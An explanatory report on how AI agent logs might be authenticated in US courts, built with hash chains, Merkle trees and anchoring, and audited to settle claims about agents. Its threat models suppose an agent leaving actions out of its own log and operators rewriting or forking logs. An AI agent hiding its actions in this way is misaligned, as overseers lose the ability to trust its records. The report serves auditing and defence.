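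If the evidence holds up, it settles what the page contained, but the parties could still argue over whether the consultancy should have checked the page again before the client relied on the memo.

### Getting the snapshot and the log into a US court

US federal courts require less than archivists do before admitting a record. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item is normally enough, so the consultancy's records manager could probably get the snapshot admitted by explaining how the firm captured and stored it.

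The Supreme Court remarked in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps in a chain of custody normally affect the weight of the evidence and not its admissibility. If the consultancy moved its files to a new storage provider in January and nobody logged the move, the jury would probably still see the snapshot, and the client's lawyer would tell them about the unlogged move.

A hash can make up for some gaps in a file's custody record, which is not possible with physical evidence such as a bag of white powder. If the file's hash in April matches a value that an outsider has held since November, it hardly matters who had the file in between.

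The consultancy could authenticate the log itself under Rule 901(b)(9), which covers the output of a process or system. The party describes the system and shows that it produces an accurate result. A developer might explain when the harness writes an entry, where it gets the time, and how the log has performed in tests. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the Texas Law Review's site, discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authentication with reliability. The criticism seems fair, since a log with wrong times can still be the genuine log of a badly built harness. But the committee's reporter warned in a memo that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

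Two further rules, in force since December 2017, let a written certificate from a qualified person replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates, which suits the harness's log. Rule 902(14) suits the snapshot. It covers data copied from a device or file if a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original. The other side must have notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. Neither certificate establishes that the contents are accurate, and according to the official note to Rule 902(13), an opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

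The client might claim that the snapshot is an AI fabrication. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims but has not proposed it for adoption. Under the working draft, the challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, and a certificate alone would not exempt that party from doing so. A general complaint that web pages are easy to fake would not be enough. The draft note cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A good custody log would become much more valuable if the client did find something suspicious.

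### Hearsay and the output of machines

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the opponent can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. If the consultancy offered the agency's page to prove that the subsidy closed on 30 June, the page would be hearsay and would need an exception, such as the one for public records. In the dispute with the client, the page is not hearsay because the consultancy only wants to prove what it showed the public on 3 November.

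Federal courts often hold that pure machine output falls outside the hearsay rule, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the parties disputed which side of the US-Mexico border a man was on when agents arrested him. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though one that a user had placed and labelled by hand would have been classic hearsay. The court treated doubts about whether the program worked properly as a matter of authentication.

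On that reasoning, the times, tool names and hashes that a harness writes automatically are not hearsay. An employee's note in the same log is still a human statement, even though it is stored on a computer. The model's sentences are harder to classify. No person composed "the subsidy closes on 30 June 2027", but the sentence may repeat what an official at the agency wrote, and a court could treat it as the official's statement relayed by a machine.

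Employees' entries may be admitted under the exception for business records, Rule 803(6). A person with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must keep such records regularly, and making them must be its regular practice. A custodian or a certificate must establish all this, and the exception fails if the opponent shows that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy. A consultancy that logs every run is much better placed to meet these requirements than one that starts logging when a client complains. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway engineer's statement about an accident as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running the railway. An employee's note explaining the memo, written after the client's complaint, would face the same objection.

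Furman's committee also thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool for AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disagrees in a forthcoming article whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. He points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although the officer generally couldn't repeat the same accusation from a bystander. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to separate good evidence from bad. For agents, this change would matter most for the model's reports about its own work, such as a message that it has sent an email. The rules for automatic delivery records would presumably stay the same.

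### Proposed Rule 707

The committee preferred to borrow from the law on experts. Rule 702 requires a court to check an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion, and it covers an expert who relies on AI. It doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the AI's output alone, through a certificate or a witness who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button". Courts had trouble with unexamined computer evidence long before AI. In Britain, the Post Office notoriously prosecuted its branch managers using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system.

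The first draft of Rule 707 covered "machine-generated evidence". National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the draft applied when a party offered such evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a human witness. The party would then have to meet Rule 702's four requirements: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case.

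The committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings in January and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) observed that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Some saw no need for a rule yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Testimony for the first hearing included a call for a rule "custom-made for its purpose", on the ground that wording meant for human experts translates badly to models and algorithms (U.S. Courts, 2026).

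Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That seems logically right, because the draft added a requirement where there was arguably none. It is harder to say whether lawyers would have read the draft as an invitation to skip experts.

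On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now, and Furman reported this to its parent committee for the meeting of 3 and 4 June. The members had meanwhile worked on a revised text, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof such as validation tests could suffice. Under the draft note, judges should also review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the rule were adopted in this form, the quality of an agent's log could affect whether a jury hears the agent's conclusions.

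The committee put off the question to its autumn meeting so that technologists and lawyers could comment. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists that meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, the purpose of the October symposium is to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee meets next on 5 January 2027.

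Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would apply to only some of the records an agent produces. A witness needs no expertise to testify that an email went out at 10:58, so the rule would not cover a log entry recording the time. It would probably not cover the closing date either, since anyone can read a date off a page. It would apply if the agent had concluded that the client's accounts showed signs of fraud.

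### Where the custody analogy stops

An agent's memo is more like a blood test result than a sealed exhibit. A sealed exhibit should stay unchanged, whereas the memo and the test result are both produced from material collected earlier. In a blood test, custody entries record the tube's movement from the nurse who draws the blood to the laboratory, where an analyst uses the blood to produce a number. The entries show whose blood it was. To trust the number, a court also needs to know the method, the condition of the instrument and what the analyst did.

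Courts already treat this production step separately. Furman's report summarises *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which a forensic expert told a jury about a drug test that another analyst had carried out. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the absent analyst's testimonial statements violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Perfect custody of the drugs would not have overcome that objection. The memo has no analyst whom either side could call to testify, so its production record matters more.

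For the memo, such a record would include the model and harness versions, the settings, the full context for the step that produced the sentence about the closing date, and the model's output. It would refer to the agency's page by its hash in the custody log, linking the two sets of documents. The finished memo then needs its own chain of custody, from the harness to the client's inbox.

Custody rules also assume that items stay separate. A laboratory that mixed two people's blood would have to throw the sample away, but an agent mixes sources as a normal part of its work. On a long run, the harness may even save space by replacing a page with the model's summary of it, and the model then works from that summary. A flawless custody log for the original page would not show that the summary had dropped a condition on who may apply, so the consultancy has to keep the summary as a new item and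 record what it came from.

A laboratory can also keep half the sample for retesting. If the consultancy has kept the full context, it can do something similar by giving that context to the same version of the model several times. Ten replies of "30 June 2027" would show that this context tends to produce that date, but not whether the model took it from the agency or the newspaper.

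## How tamper-evident logs work

Tamper-evident logging partly answers the lawyer's objection that the consultancy could have made up its custody log in April. It lets a reader detect changes to a log, provided the reader has at least one value that the log's keeper could not alter. It doesn't stop anyone from making those changes.

### Chaining four log entries

Suppose the harness logged the run of 3 November 2026 in four entries. Whenever it writes an entry, it computes the hash of the previous entry and stores that hash in the new one. Agent logs commonly use SHA-256, a hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters. The table uses invented four-character hashes.

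| Entry | Event | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, web search, results received | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10:42, agency's page fetched, cached copy | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | 10:57, memo written | b27c | 81d4 |
| 4 | 10:58, memo emailed to the client | 81d4 | c6e0 |

The harness doesn't need to store the last column, because anyone can compute it from the entries.

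Now suppose that in April an employee deletes the words "cached copy" from entry 2 because they suggest that the agent worked from an outdated page. A verifier checks the entries in order. Entry 1 still hashes to 3f9a, which matches the value in entry 2. Entry 2 now hashes to 5a13, but entry 3 contains b27c, so verification fails between entries 2 and 3. Entry 3 still hashes to 81d4, the value in entry 4. This suggests that somebody changed entry 2, but the chain can't restore the deleted words.

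*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, states that changing a record invalidates every later stored hash. Strictly, the change breaks only one link, but a forger who wants to hide it has to recompute all the later hashes.

A hash also changes if a program saves an entry's fields in a different order, even though the meaning is the same. Log formats therefore define one exact way to write an entry before it is hashed. Sharif's format uses a published scheme for doing this in JSON, a common text format for data.

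### Rebuilding the chain

The employee in the example could have hidden the edit with a little more work. Replacing b27c with 5a13 in entry 3 repairs the broken link but gives entry 3 a new hash, so the employee must also update entry 4. A computer can repeat these updates through a very long log in minutes, and the rebuilt chain passes every internal check.

Only the hash of the last entry gives the forgery away. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the contents of the entries and H is the hash function, each hash is

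hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

and so depends on everything before it. After the rebuild, the last hash might be 9d72 instead of c6e0. A verifier who has held c6e0 since November will notice, whereas one who has only the log will not. The last entry is also the weak point of a chain that nobody has rebuilt. No later entry contains its hash, so someone can alter it or cut it off without breaking a link.

Digital signatures make rebuilding harder. The harness signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log files but doesn't have the private key can't produce valid signatures for the rebuilt entries. The consultancy has the key, so signatures don't protect the client against the consultancy. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would require operators to keep signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware.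 This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but a firm that controls the hardware can still use it to sign new entries.

In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine, including its keys. The machine hashes its current key to get the next one, then deletes the old key. An intruder who arrives at noon finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the one used at eleven. The intruder can't change the earlier entries without detection, but can forge anything the machine logs from then on. Someone outside must hold the starting key to check the old entries, and a firm that kept that key for itself could forge all of them.

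A trusted timestamp is a more direct safeguard against the consultancy. A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the log. The consultancy could have c6e0 stamped on 3 November, but no honest authority would give it a November stamp for 9d72 in April. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who introduced practical timestamping for digital documents in 1991, proposed linking each timestamp to earlier ones by hashes so that a dishonest authority couldn't easily insert a backdated one.

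Timestamping is one form of anchoring, which means lodging a log's latest hash with a party or medium that the log's keeper can't alter. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an anchor proves the log existed in a particular form no later than the time of the anchor, and that a copy that still matches has not changed since. The anchor doesn't establish when the events happened, who wrote the entries or whether the entries are true. The keeper can also rewrite anything it has logged since the last anchor. If the consultancy anchored its logs every Friday, it could have changed this one at any time from Tuesday 3 November until that Friday.

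### Merkle trees

To check one entry of a long chain against the chain's last hash, a verifier has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much shorter. Suppose a more detailed log of the memo run has eight entries. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root.

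```
                    root
          H1234              H5678
       H12      H34       H56      H78
     H1  H2   H3  H4    H5  H6   H7  H8
```

Here H5 is the hash of entry 5, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 together, and so on. Changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose entry 5 records the text of the agency's page, and the consultancy wants to show the client's lawyer this entry but keep the other seven private. It hands over entry 5 together with H6, H78 and H1234. The lawyer then makes four calculations:

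1. Hash entry 5 to get H5.
2. Hash H5 and H6 together to get H56.
3. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5678.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together to get the root.

If the result equals the root that the consultancy anchored in November, entry 5 was in the log at that time. The three extra hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,024 entries needs ten hashes, and a log of about a million needs twenty, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

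A consistency proof shows that a later version of a log only adds entries to an earlier one. Suppose the lawyer received a root when the log had six entries, and that root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the consultancy supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The lawyer first hashes H1234 with H56, which should give the old root. The lawyer then hashes H56 with H78, and H1234 with the result, which should give the new root. If somebody had changed entry 2 between the two versions, H1234 would have changed, and no single value of H1234 would produce both roots.

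Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how a log can provide both kinds of proof efficiently. Certificate Transparency, which three Google engineers specified in 2013, applied the idea to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Its public logs let a site's owner discover any certificate that someone else obtained in the site's name.

### When readers see different histories

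A fork, which cryptographers also call equivocation, occurs when a log's keeper shows different histories to different readers. On 3 November the consultancy might prepare two versions that agree on entry 1 but differ from entry 2 onwards, one with the words "cached copy" and one without. It could show the first to its insurer and the second to the client. Both chains and their signatures would be valid, so the insurer and the client could detect the fork only by comparing what they received.

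Consistency proofs make this comparison possible even if one version is longer than the other, because nobody can construct a valid proof between roots from different histories. Someone still has to ask for the proof. Timestamps don't solve the problem by themselves either, because a stamp shows that a version existed but not that it was the only one. The consultancy could have both versions stamped on the same day and later produce whichever one suited it.

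### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a prototype that uses these mechanisms for AI agents. Each event has eight fields. In the entry for the memo's email, "intent" would contain the model's request to the email tool, and "execution" would contain the call that the harness actually sent. "Policy evaluation" lists the automatic checks on the request and their results, and "human approval" names anyone who authorised it. "Effects" holds the tool's reply. "Context provenance" lists the sources the agent consumed, with their hashes, so it should include both the agency's page and the newspaper article. "Code provenance" identifies the versions of the agent and its tools, and "delegation provenance" identifies any other agent that passed on the task. The team left out the model's reasoning, partly because vendors may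 prohibit customers from logging it.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, normally 100 events. It then hashes the tree's root together with the hash posted for the previous batch, and posts the result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the hash posted for the next one no longer matches the log.

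The threat model follows Schneier and Kelsey. An attacker takes over the agent's machine and tries to edit, delete or reorder earlier entries, or to fork the log. At least one safeguard must survive: the anchored values, the verifiers' keys, or a copy of the log on another machine. Nobody can trust entries that the machine writes after the takeover. The threat model also includes operators who want to rewrite their own logs. A dishonest operator controls the machine from the beginning, so every entry counts as written after the takeover, and anchoring can only prevent the operator from changing entries later.

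To find out what each layer contributes, Bindschaedler and colleagues started with plain logging and added the eight fields, the hash chain, the Merkle trees and the anchoring one at a time. They then made each kind of alteration at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table gives the share of alterations that the verifier detected.

| Alteration | Plain log, or eight fields only | Hash chain added | Merkle trees added | Anchoring added |
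|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed one edit and one deletion in ten because the last event has no successor. The Merkle trees caught these because the verifier could compare the event with a hash that the recorder had stored when it closed the batch. An attacker who could also rewrite that stored hash would escape detection, so the outside anchor is still necessary. These results all follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as designed and doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

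The full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to log each event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the abstract presents the totals as the added amounts. The slowest one per cent of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Even that is short compared with the time it takes to fetch a web page.

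Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a lower-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The team measured the computation on a test network and converted it to dollars with assumed prices. Using batches of ten would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95, but would leave an attacker only about ten seconds to rewrite an event before it was anchored, assuming one event per second. A firm like the consultancy would be better off anchoring at the end of every run. At eight events per run, a batch of 100 would take a dozen or more memos to fill, and the earliest events could go unanchored for days.

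The structured fields also made information easier to find. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the right field returned only that one. The researchers warn that part of this gain comes from the search tool.

Most of the workloads consisted of synthetic events that a program generated using rough frequencies from public documentation. The only real agent data were 38 events from five coding runs, which the team used to check the overhead. The evaluation included no independent investigators or real incidents.

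The researchers explicitly did not aim to guarantee that the log records every action, and integrity checks alone provably cannot guarantee this. They suggest running the recorder in a protected part of the processor that lets outsiders verify which code it is running. This would make it harder for an action to bypass the recorder, but they haven't built it.

### Encrypting and erasing entries

Privacy law can require a firm to erase personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change. The usual solution is to keep the sensitive content, called the payload, outside the chain. In Agent Flight Recorder, the chain and the trees cover only a short record of each event, with the time, the tool's name and the payload's hash, so anyone can verify the chain without reading a payload. The payload, such as the memo and the client's address, is stored separately and can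 be encrypted.

To allow selective disclosure, the recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those payloads, and checks them against the hashes in the chain. Those keys don't decrypt any other event. A court could defeat this by ordering the firm to hand over a batch key, which decrypts every event in the batch.

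Destroying a key makes its payload unreadable, and the chain can still be verified because the payload's hash remains. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event's key is ineffective while the batch key exists, since software can derive the event key again. By their formulas, software can also recompute the batch key from the master secret, so the master secret would have to be deleted too. A firm that expects many erasure requests could instead give each payload its own random key, but it would then have to store all the keys safely.

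*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a simpler approach for a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. The gateway empties the encrypted payload fields of old entries but never deletes the entries. It also adds each erasure to the chain as a new event, so a reader can see that it happened.

Sharif's format handles erasure less well. The operator replaces the erased record with a "tombstone" that states the reason for the deletion and its date. The tombstone has a different hash, so it breaks the link to the next record. The tombstone therefore also contains the original record's hash, and verifiers accept the break if that hash matches the one stored in the next record. But no link in the chain protects the stated reason or date. An employee with write access could turn an embarrassing record into a tombstone, give a privacy request as the reason, and still pass the check. Anchoring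 wouldn't help, because the tombstone keeps the original hash. Kodathala's practice of logging the erasure as a new event is better.

The hash that remains can also reveal short or predictable content. Someone who knew the wording of the erased payload but not the closing date could hash the text with every plausible date until the result matched. Adding a random number to the payload before hashing prevents this, as long as the firm erases the number along with the payload.

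### Where to anchor the log

The consultancy has several places to lodge its latest hash.

| Anchor | What the client has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The consultancy or its storage provider | The client can't independently rule out a replacement |
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its signing key | The consultancy could have two versions stamped |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, and outsiders who compare its roots | Forks go unnoticed if nobody compares |
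| Public blockchain | That the blockchain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Fees, delays, and uncertainty about whose account made the entry |

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file for a fixed period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for internal audits. They think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for organisations that have agreed on an auditor. They reserve the blockchain for parties that have not agreed on any intermediary.

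They also argue that a public blockchain is the only option that requires no agreement in advance, which seems overstated. The consultancy still has to announce its blockchain account beforehand, because otherwise it could anchor two versions from two accounts and later reveal only one. A court might also accept a stamp from a reputable authority the client had never heard of. The team did not build or measure the alternatives, so the comparison rests on argument.

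As Brömme explains, when several agents anchor their records to a blockchain at the same time, the order of their hashes may depend on fees and network delays, so the records need their own sequence numbers.

For a single memo, the consultancy could use an even simpler method and print the hash of entry 3, 81d4, at the bottom of the email to the client. The client could then use the hash to detect later changes to the first three entries, including the words "cached copy". The hash wouldn't cover entry 4, which the harness writes after sending the email.

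None of these anchors stores the log itself. If the consultancy loses its files and nobody has a copy, the anchored hash shows only that a log once existed.

### Draft standards for signed agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft's presence on the IETF website doesn't mean the IETF supports it. A draft gains standing when an IETF working group adopts it. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors submit a new version.

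In June, the IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) published its general architecture as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An organisation signs a statement, and a transparency service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The architecture wasn't designed specifically for agents. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists three other drafts that the group has adopted, two on receipts and one on programming interfaces. It lists more than a dozen proposals for agent records only as "related" documents.

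In Emirdag's draft, the agent's operator signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a change to an outside system that is hard to undo. An independent custodian checks each record and keeps the chain. Later readers verify the content's hash, the link to the previous record, the signature and the sequence number. The memo's email would probably count as material, but fetching the agency's page would not, and might appear only as hashes in a list of tool calls. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and the custodian could collude, and that the guarantees are void if one organisation plays both roles. The draft overstates how well the log reveals omissions. It treats a gap in the sequence numbers as evidence that someone suppressed a record, but an action that the operator never numbers leaves no gap.

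In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for recording whole sessions, including messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. Their first goal is to assure readers that the record matches the conversation that took place. A signature alone can't do this, so they also plan to use evidence about the software that made the recording. In slides for an IETF meeting, they asked for a working group to take on the draft, preferably a new one with a narrow remit.

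The IETF working group on vCon, a container format for recorded conversations, could also take on this work. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes putting an agent's session in the same container as the human conversation it belongs to. The IETF's minutes for 22 July 2026 record a discussion of the idea but no decision to adopt it. One participant suggested extending the group's charter to agent sessions once the group finishes its current work.

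Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by shared identifiers. They argue that an agent's own records aren't enough to prove to a third party what it did, because the operator could deny them. In the memo case, the mail gateway would provide the service's record. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session in May to form a working group on the subject.

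| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture (RFC 9943) | June 2026 | Proposed Standard |
| SCITT drafts on receipts and interfaces | June to November 2026 | Adopted by the SCITT group |
| Emirdag | April 2026, revised in October | Individual |
| Sharif | March 2026 | Individual |
| Birkholz and colleagues on conversation records | February 2026 | Individual |
| McCarthy-Howe | May 2026 | Individual |
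| Kühlewind and Birkholz | September 2026 | Individual |

A firm that picks one of the individual formats now may have to convert its logs to another later. Conversion changes the hashes, so the firm would need to keep the original files too for its old anchors to remain useful.

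## What a log must contain to settle a claim about an agent

A firm that chains, signs and anchors every entry in an agent's log still can't settle a dispute if the harness never recorded the fact in question. The facts a log needs depend on what someone will later claim about the agent, so Zhao and colleagues, in a book chapter from October 2026, start with the claim and work out which records could settle it.

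### When a claim is auditable

"A person approves every external email" is a typical claim for a firm to make about its agent. Zhao and colleagues would call it auditable only if the firm specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
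- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the log contains. The definition draws on accounting, where, under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Setting the decision rule early also stops the firm from choosing a convenient one later, for example by deciding after a complaint that a click in a chat window counts as approval.

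An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one of those actions violated the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor can establish it only if the record that should contain the approval is complete for the relevant period.

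### Why support needs more evidence than contradiction

The proofs in the chapter rest on a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

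Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid approvals. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the rule must return "undecidable". This is the same-records lemma, which applies whenever two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them.

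Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** Suppose a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong anyway. If it is true, there is another possible history with one extra violation, which the audited party left out of its log. The records are the same, so by the lemma no sound rule can return "supported".
- **Authorisation.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment, but no independent record shows this for one of the emails. Perhaps only the agent's own interface recorded the approval, or the independent entry omits the recipient. Another history in which nobody gave that approval could leave the same records, so support is again impossible.
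- **Integrity versus completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and anchors cover the entries that the audited party submits. An omitted action changes none of those entries, so they verify equally well in both histories. If no independent record would reveal the omission, these safeguards can't justify "supported".

A claim about every action is easier to contradict than to support, because one violation makes it false. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete independent log of approvals contains none that covers it, the claim that every email was approved is false in every history that fits those records. The corollaries give only the minimum requirements for support. An auditor would also need to know, for instance, that no email could bypass the gateway.

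The model excludes invented log entries, which favors the audited party. Allowing them would only add possible histories, so it wouldn't make any claim easier to support, but it would weaken a contradiction that relies on the agent's own log to show who sent an email. What counts as "independent" also depends on who is asking. A manager checking on the agent's team can rely on the IT department's gateway, but a client suing the firm may regard the whole firm as the audited party.

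### The email case in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The auditable version of the firm's claim about human approval is narrower than the original: during March, every email that the agent sent to an outside address with an attachment complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to fall within a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent logs its actions, the server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

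| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries from the agent, server and gateway for one email | That email complied |
| C | A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant in a complete server log | That email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
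| D | An email with no grant reference, and a gap in the server's log for that hour | That email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable |

The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March. State B is the best evidence an auditor could have about a single email, but to settle the March claim, the auditor would still have to find a match for every other delivery.

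In state C, a person may well have wanted the email sent. The agent's interface recorded a confirmation under that person's account, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. Even a grant wouldn't show what the approver understood.

The two undecidable emails need different follow-up. In state D, the firm lost part of the server's log when it moved to new storage. That is a record-keeping failure, and reporting it as an unapproved email would be a mistake. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, an auditor could tell which happened.

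Zhao and colleagues wrote the records themselves and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works. They outline a test in which someone would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often the method gives the right verdict.

### From actions to written claims

A gateway can observe an email, but no comparable component can observe where a sentence came from. The record therefore has to connect the memo's sentence about the closing date to a source. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for records of origin.

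W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a memo. An activity, such as writing the memo, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "AI agent". W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each version of a web page as a separate entity, which keeps the agency's page of 3 November distinct from the version edited on 20 November.

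In PROV's notation, part of the memo's history might look like this:

```
used(writing, agencyPage_3Nov)
used(writing, newspaperArticle)
wasGeneratedBy(memo, writing)
wasDerivedFrom(memo, agencyPage_3Nov)
```

The harness can record the first three lines because it supplied the context and saved the memo, but it can't observe the fourth. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. PROV can express a derivation but deliberately doesn't specify how to establish one. It also lets people group statements into a bundle and record who made them, so the consultancy could attribute the first three lines to the harness and the fourth to the model.

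*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language models. It treats every call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt, a particular model and that model's settings, and generates a response. Each tool execution that depended on the response links back to that call. Developers mark each tool in their code and send model requests through a wrapper, which captures the prompts and responses.

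The team designed the system for a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a model chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one error could spread through the whole part. In a workflow that imitated this process, a user could trace a bad decision back to its prompt and sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected. The team demonstrated five such queries but did not measure how often a trace is complete or correct.

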